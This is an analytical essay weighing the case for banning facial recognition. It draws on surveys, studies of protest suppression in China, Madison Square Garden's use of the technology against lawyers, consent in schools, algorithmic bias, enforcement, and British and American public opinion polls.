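The most direct evidence on whether cameras keep people away comes from a Home Office survey of 3,920 people in England and Wales, *Public attitudes to police use of facial recognition technology* (2025). Respondents said whether police use of live facial recognition in a particular public area would affect their decision to go there. Sixty-seven per cent said it would make no difference, 17 per cent would consider avoiding the area or spending less time there, 4 per cent would avoid it completely, and 8 per cent would be more willing to go. Members of ethnic minorities were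 more likely to say they would stay away or consider it. Respondents were predicting their own behaviour, and the question did not mention protests, where people may have more reason to fear identification.

Experiments on surveillance have mostly concerned the internet. For *Dataveillance inhibits legitimate communication*, Festic, Büchi and colleagues sent 827 Swiss internet users 19 news articles over six weeks. For each article, participants randomly received either a version that mentioned data surveillance or one that did not. Both versions of one article covered American abortion bans, but only the surveillance version described women deleting period-tracking apps.

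After reading articles about surveillance, participants felt less comfortable sharing their opinions online, by 0.17 points on a five-point scale. The odds that they felt comfortable searching for sensitive information fell by 13 per cent. Yet people who happened to receive more of these articles were not consistently less comfortable than the others. The experiment is good evidence that reading about surveillance has a small, temporary effect, but it did not test the effect of walking past a police camera.

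Festic and colleagues summarise earlier studies, which had mixed results. Traffic to 48 privacy-sensitive Wikipedia articles fell after the 2013 revelations about American surveillance. But a survey in Hong Kong found no direct chilling effect on expression after the national security law, and opponents of the government who feared the law became more politically active.

Stronger evidence that facial recognition reduces protest comes from China. Police there buy more of it after unrest, so a simple comparison of places with and without it would mislead. Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023), in *AI-tocracy*, solved this problem with the weather, which makes protests more or less likely and which no police force controls. For each prefecture and quarter they estimated:

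unrest = a × (police AI) + b × (protest weather) + c × (protest weather × police AI) + controls

Here "police AI" means the facial recognition contracts that local security agencies had already signed. The same weather led to less unrest where police had more of the technology. With all variables measured in standard deviations, the effect of weather on unrest was 0.92, and one standard deviation more police AI reduced it by 0.23, or about a quarter.

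AI that other government departments bought made no significant difference, so good local administration is a less likely explanation. But the estimate of c is imprecise, and in the simplest version of the model it was significant only at the 10 per cent level. Contracts also don't show how police used what they bought.

*Limited Deterrence, Strong Preemption*, a study presented in August 2026, combined 8.2 million street-view images with records of 136,330 protests in China. Cities with more facial recognition had fewer protests, while camera density alone had no reliable effect on how many protests a city had. Protests were rarer within 200 metres of the most heavily monitored places, but some may have moved a few streets away. The study concludes that people adapt to visible cameras, while facial recognition lets the authorities find organisers and stop them before a protest grows.

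If that is right, most of the decline in China comes from what police do to the people they identify, not from fear of cameras. According to Privacy International's *Facial recognition changes power balance of protests*, Moscow police have reportedly arrested people who might have been on their way to a protest. British police can't lawfully arrest someone just for attending a lawful march, so the Chinese results don't predict what cameras would do in London. But they indicate what similar equipment could do if the law changed, as it did in Hungary when parliament banned Pride marches.

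### How installed systems find new uses

Campaigners also argue that safeguards cannot last. A system built for one purpose can usually serve another if someone adds faces to the watchlist. Whoever controls it will eventually have a reason to do so, and they or their successors can change or ignore the rules. Campaigners conclude that the only dependable protection is not to install it. In *We Asked Americans About Government Surveillance in 2022. Now It's Happening*, Karpa calls this problem a "ratchet effect", because governments find surveillance systems easier to build than to dismantle.

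If the possibility of police misuse justified a ban, it would also justify banning DNA databases and number plate cameras. To justify a ban on facial recognition in particular, campaigners need evidence that new uses are likely and that rules fail to prevent them.

Madison Square Garden Entertainment first installed facial recognition to spot people it considered dangerous, according to TicketNews' *Madison Square Garden Entertainment Unable to Dodge Facial ID Lawsuit* (2024). In June 2022 it began using the system to spot lawyers from firms that were suing it, too. Fortune (2023) reported that the company said keeping legal adversaries out was good policy, and accused lawmakers who objected of siding with lawyers for "ticket scalpers and other money grabbers".

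Lawyers and officials tried several ways to stop the exclusions:

- In November 2022 a judge ruled that some of the lawyers could attend concerts and plays if they had valid tickets, but the ruling did not cover Knicks games. An appeals court later sided with the Garden, as Fox Business' *New York appeals court says Madison Square Garden can ban lawyers* reports.
- The state's attorney general warned that the policy might break anti-discrimination laws and discourage lawyers from taking on sexual harassment cases against the company, according to CBS News' *New York Attorney General Letitia James says Madison Square Garden lawyer ban*.
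- The state liquor authority charged the company with breaking a rule that licensed venues must admit the public. It dropped those charges in July 2026, and three venues paid $10,000 each over an unauthorised corporate change instead, according to Kost (2026), in *State drops case over MSG lawyer blacklist, issues $30K fine for paperwork*.

The Garden's example is strong evidence that owners find new uses for facial recognition, but weaker evidence that safeguards fail, because none of these disputes involved a rule that limited its watchlist to dangerous people. Hoylman-Sigal (2023), in *Senator Brad Hoylman-Sigal Responds to Attacks by James Dolan*, proposed closing the "sporting event" loophole in the state's civil rights law. This would have protected the lawyers' access to games but allowed the Garden to keep its cameras running.

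The company also compiled a file of activists' comments and tweets about its cameras, according to Cox's *Madison Square Garden Made Dossier on Activists Who Opposed Facial Recognition* (2026). The file does not show that the company used the cameras to search for those activists. *Wired* reported that the company tracked celebrities and categorised them by race, sexuality and gender, and the company is suing the magazine, according to Paste's *MSG is suing Wired over recent surveillance article* (2026).

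Installed systems are sometimes shut down. Lockport's school district had already paid for its cameras but turned them off when New York suspended biometric technology in schools. That took a law specifically about biometrics, whereas Madison Square Garden's opponents had to rely on laws written for other purposes.

### Consent in schools

Schools often justify facial recognition by asking parents to agree to it. In its December 2026 essay, Privacy International argues that consent must be free, informed and optional, and that parents' agreement rarely meets this standard because they often have no realistic way to refuse the cameras. Most countries require children to attend school, and parents who refuse to send them may face prosecution. Other schools nearby may belong to the same authority, charge fees or be religious. Few parents have the time, money and skills to teach their children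 at home.

A choice is free only if people can refuse without much disadvantage, and families may hesitate to refuse a school even if no teacher pressures them. Regulators and judges in Sweden and France reasoned in much the same way, but the moral argument does not depend on European data protection law.

A school can reply by offering an easy alternative, such as letting pupils who dislike the canteen's face scanner pay by card. Britain's regulator was willing to accept consent for that use. This can work because the scanner at the till only needs to read the faces of pupils who step up to it. But a camera above a doorway has to process every face before it can identify whose parents agreed, so it scans even the children whose families refused.

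The consent argument can't justify a ban by itself. Schools keep registers and set exams without asking for consent, because they couldn't function otherwise. Supporters of a ban must also show that facial recognition is unnecessary. Privacy International points out that in many countries, organisations may collect only the data they need, whether or not people agree. That rules out facial recognition for attendance and lunch, since a teacher can call out names and a pupil can carry a card. It would be harder to rule out a camera shown to prevent violence, but no one has produced that evidence.

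Selinger and Hartzog (2019), in *The Inconsentability of Facial Surveillance*, extend the objection to adults. They argue that individuals can't judge the risks and that their consent doesn't protect interests that people share. For example, if nine shoppers in ten agree to face scans, more shops will install cameras, and the tenth shopper will have fewer places to shop without being scanned. Barrett (2020), a lawyer at Georgetown University, starts from the harms to young people and also concludes that both government and commercial use should end, partly because adults suffer some of the same harms.

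### Error and bias

The argument from error is probably the best known. Facial recognition sometimes identifies the wrong person, many products make this mistake more often for some groups, and police have arrested innocent people as a result. No one should face a higher risk of arrest because of their race, so police should not use the technology.

These premises support a narrower measure than a ban. The best algorithms show no measurable difference between groups in some tests, so the objection applies to bad products and careless police use. It could justify suspending the technology until a product passes a test, which is close to what the London panel recommended. The case for a ban weakens as accuracy improves.

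Better software would not make facial recognition entirely fair. If police scan one neighbourhood ten times as often as another of the same size, its residents will face about ten times as many false alerts, even from an unbiased algorithm. Software also cannot stop a detective from treating a lookalike as the culprit. Rules on where police put cameras and what evidence they need for an arrest could reduce both problems, so neither clearly requires a ban.

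Campaigners still use the argument from error partly because it has identifiable victims, such as Robert Williams in Detroit. The loss of anonymity is harder to illustrate, since it is difficult to identify people who stayed away from a protest because of it. The two arguments also support each other, because correcting the software's mistakes would make it better at tracking everyone.

Common Dreams (2021) covered a campaign against private use of facial recognition that made both arguments. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy cited the technology's "troubled record" with darker-skinned people and youth. In an open letter, the campaign said it was naive to trust companies with biometric information at all.

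Campaigners who rely on the argument about bias take a risk, because a police force that buys an unbiased algorithm can claim to have answered them. Many people would still have other concerns. In the Home Office survey, 68 per cent worried that someone could misuse or hack the technology and 49 per cent worried about false identification, but only 20 per cent chose bias from the list of concerns. Research for the ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, found that people were most likely to feel uncomfortable if they feared for their privacy or civil liberties, or thought officers would trust the software too much.

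### Whether a ban is easier to enforce

Campaigners argue that a ban on having facial recognition technology is easier to enforce than detailed rules about using it properly. Such rules work only if someone can check who is on each watchlist, why police chose a street and whether they deleted the data. Outsiders usually can't see any of this, but they can see a camera van or a purchase contract.

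That is true of equipment, but not of a search that one police officer asks another to run, as happened in San Francisco. Police can also let outsiders observe their oversight meetings. The London mayor's office sends observers to the Metropolitan Police's facial recognition board and considers the force's controls appropriate, according to the Greater London Authority. Garbett is less confident, and quotes Baroness Casey's review of the force, which concluded that it "sees scrutiny as an intrusion". Observers may learn little from a force with that attitude.

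A lawsuit against Madison Square Garden shows how a detailed rule can fail to cover the conduct people object to. New York City forbids companies to profit from selling or trading biometric data. MediaPost's *Madison Square Garden Defeats Suit Over Facial Recognition* reports the plaintiffs' argument that the company used customers' data to reduce its legal costs. ID Tech Wire reports that Judge Lewis Kaplan dismissed the case because the company did not profit directly from the data by deterring lawsuits.

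If the city had banned businesses from scanning customers, the judge would not have had to decide what counted as profit. But a rule limiting watchlists to people who had threatened violence would also have protected the lawyers. *European Biometric Surveillance, Concrete Rules, and Uniform Enforcement* (2024) calls for concrete rules that ban, halt, punish or limit specific practices. On that view, clear wording matters at least as much as the choice between a ban and regulation.

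### What a ban would cost

The main argument against a ban is that it would give up the benefits of facial recognition. Supporters in the London Assembly credit live facial recognition with more than 2,100 arrests. Zalnieriute's *Power and Protest* cites a 2018 report by Indian police that facial recognition had identified 3,000 missing children in New Delhi in four days.

Neither figure shows how many of these people police would have found anyway, and results vary greatly. Zalnieriute also notes that South Wales Police scanned more than 50,000 faces at mass gatherings in 2019 and identified nine people for arrest. Even so, under a ban police would probably take longer to catch some dangerous people and to find some missing children.

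An emergency exception would recover part of the benefit, but only if police kept the equipment ready, as the EU's AI Act lets them do. Lawmakers therefore have to decide which worries them more, the emergency or the equipment that would remain afterwards.

A ban can also prohibit harmless uses. EFF wants to ban government use but opposes a ban on private use, because some people may choose to use the technology to lock their phones or to demonstrate its dangers. It would rather require companies to obtain informed, opt-in consent. A ban can partly address this objection by covering only identification or by exempting personal devices.

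Hartzog, in *Normalizing Facial Recognition Technology and The End of Obscurity*, doubts that such uses are harmless, because they accustom people to face scanning and make mass surveillance easier to accept. The president of the vendor FaceFirst similarly expected universities to accept the technology as they got used to it. Yet people still distinguish between settings. In the Home Office survey, 81 per cent thought live facial recognition by police was acceptable at airports, but only 38 per cent thought so for schools. Familiarity may change those views over time, but that possibility is a weak reason to stop someone from unlocking a phone with their face.

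Organisations might also switch to tracking that is harder to notice. An essay on the website of NCRC, an American coalition of community groups, argues that a ban achieves nothing if companies identify people by their smartphones instead. It proposes rules for every stage of surveillance, from identifying people to combining data about them and treating them differently as a result. Such substitutes already exist. Karpa describes immigration officers buying phone location data that came from advertising.

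People can be tracked in other ways, which is a good reason to regulate those methods too, but not to exempt facial recognition. A protester can leave a phone at home but can't hide their face as easily. A ban can also cover gait, voice and other bodily traits, as Access Now's letter demands, though phone tracking would still need its own law.

Finally, a moratorium with conditions might protect people as well as a ban, with less risk of being wrong. Jack Coulson of Big Brother Watch wants police to stop using live facial recognition until Parliament passes strict laws, according to the group's *Londoners increasingly sceptical of facial recognition technology* (2026). While it lasts, a moratorium stops the cameras as effectively as a ban, and police have to make the case for turning them back on.

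A moratorium suits people who mainly worry about errors, because independent tests could show when to lift it. No test could satisfy people who object to accurate identification, and a moratorium that ended once the software became accurate would end when that harm was greatest.

### Schools, streets, shops and exams

The case for a ban is strongest in schools, although pupils have little anonymity to lose there because their teachers already know who they are. The harm comes from constant monitoring and the lasting record it creates, and families can't freely refuse. The benefits are small or unmeasured, and schools can still take attendance and sell lunch without facial recognition.

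Streets are the hardest case because the arguments on both sides are strongest there. People can't meaningfully consent to a camera by walking past a sign, and protests depend on public space. But police make most of their useful identifications in public places, including some that lead to arrests for serious violence. Someone who trusts the police and courts to enforce limits may reasonably prefer regulation, but expecting a future government to remove those limits is a strong reason to want a ban.

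In shops and venues, consent can work for an optional service such as a faster queue, but not when the system scans everyone to find people the owner has excluded. Customers can go elsewhere only while enough competitors don't use the cameras, and Lane notes that many New York stores already use facial recognition. The danger of new uses is especially clear here because owners write their own watchlists. A ban on covert or compulsory scanning would address these problems without forbidding services that customers choose.

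The anonymity argument barely applies to exams, since students must prove who they are to get credit. The better objections to automated proctoring are that students can't refuse it, it intrudes on their homes and it flags honest people. These objections support a ban on compulsory automated monitoring more than a ban on identity checks. A university could still supervise students in an exam hall, so it would lose less from a ban than a police force that could no longer use facial recognition to search for violent suspects.

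### What the public thinks

The Home Office survey is the best available guide to opinion in England and Wales, because it used a random sample of people aged 16 and over. But the government has an interest in the result, and its officials helped to write the questions. Ipsos' *Public back the use of facial recognition for safer streets* reports a second British poll. For the United States, Karpa describes a survey experiment on protest surveillance, and Biometric Update reports a 2019 poll by the Center for Data Innovation, a technology think tank.

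| Poll | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Home Office, 3,920 people, January 2025 | How far people "support or oppose" facial recognition in policing | 64% support, 11% oppose |
| Home Office, same survey | How acceptable it is for police to scan passers-by from a van to find suspects | 24% always, 35% usually, 29% sometimes, 8% never |
| Home Office, same survey | Where live facial recognition by police would be acceptable | Protests 64%, shopping centres and high streets 61%, schools 38% |
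| Ipsos, Britain | Whether people support 40 new vans that scan faces "to identify wanted criminals" | 64% support, 17% oppose |
| Karpa and Rochlitz, 1,000 Americans, late 2022 | Whether people approve of a system, including facial recognition, that could identify participants in an "unauthorized political protest" | 41% approve |
| Center for Data Innovation, US internet users, 2019 | Whether government should strictly limit facial recognition | 26% agree, or 18% if limits reduced public safety |

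None of these questions was about an outright ban. The closest measure is the 8 per cent of respondents who called live scanning for suspects "never acceptable", but more than half of them accepted it for murder when asked about particular crimes. Only 3 per cent of all respondents rejected it for every crime. A complete ban on police use therefore probably has little support in England and Wales. The result for schools is better for campaigners, but the question was about police cameras rather than attendance systems, and people who did not tick "schools" may not have wanted a ban there.

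Survey answers depend on the purpose mentioned in the question. *Face Recognition* (2024) describes a study of 35 uses in which people felt more comfortable with tracking at a public event when the question gave public safety and law enforcement as the purpose. The Ipsos question mentions wanted criminals but not the many other people whose faces the vans would scan. A question about mistakes drew a different response. In an Opinium poll, more than three in five Britons feared that the technology would wrongly implicate them, according to GB News' *Three in five Britons fear being wrongly caught* (2026).

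Support for regulated use also comes with conditions. Jaffer reports that 72 per cent of respondents in a London poll wanted the public to have a say in how the technology is used. Americans' support depends on who uses it as well as why. Morning Consult (2025) surveyed 2,202 registered voters and found that government uses drew the most approval, while only 37 per cent approved of social media companies using facial recognition.

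Support is lower among people with more reason to fear police attention. In the Home Office survey, 81 per cent of people who completely trusted the police supported their use of facial recognition, compared with 30 per cent of those who did not trust them at all. Black respondents and people under 35 were more likely than others to oppose it. In Karpa's survey, 33 per cent of Americans under 30 approved of the system that could identify protesters, compared with 51 per cent of those over 60.
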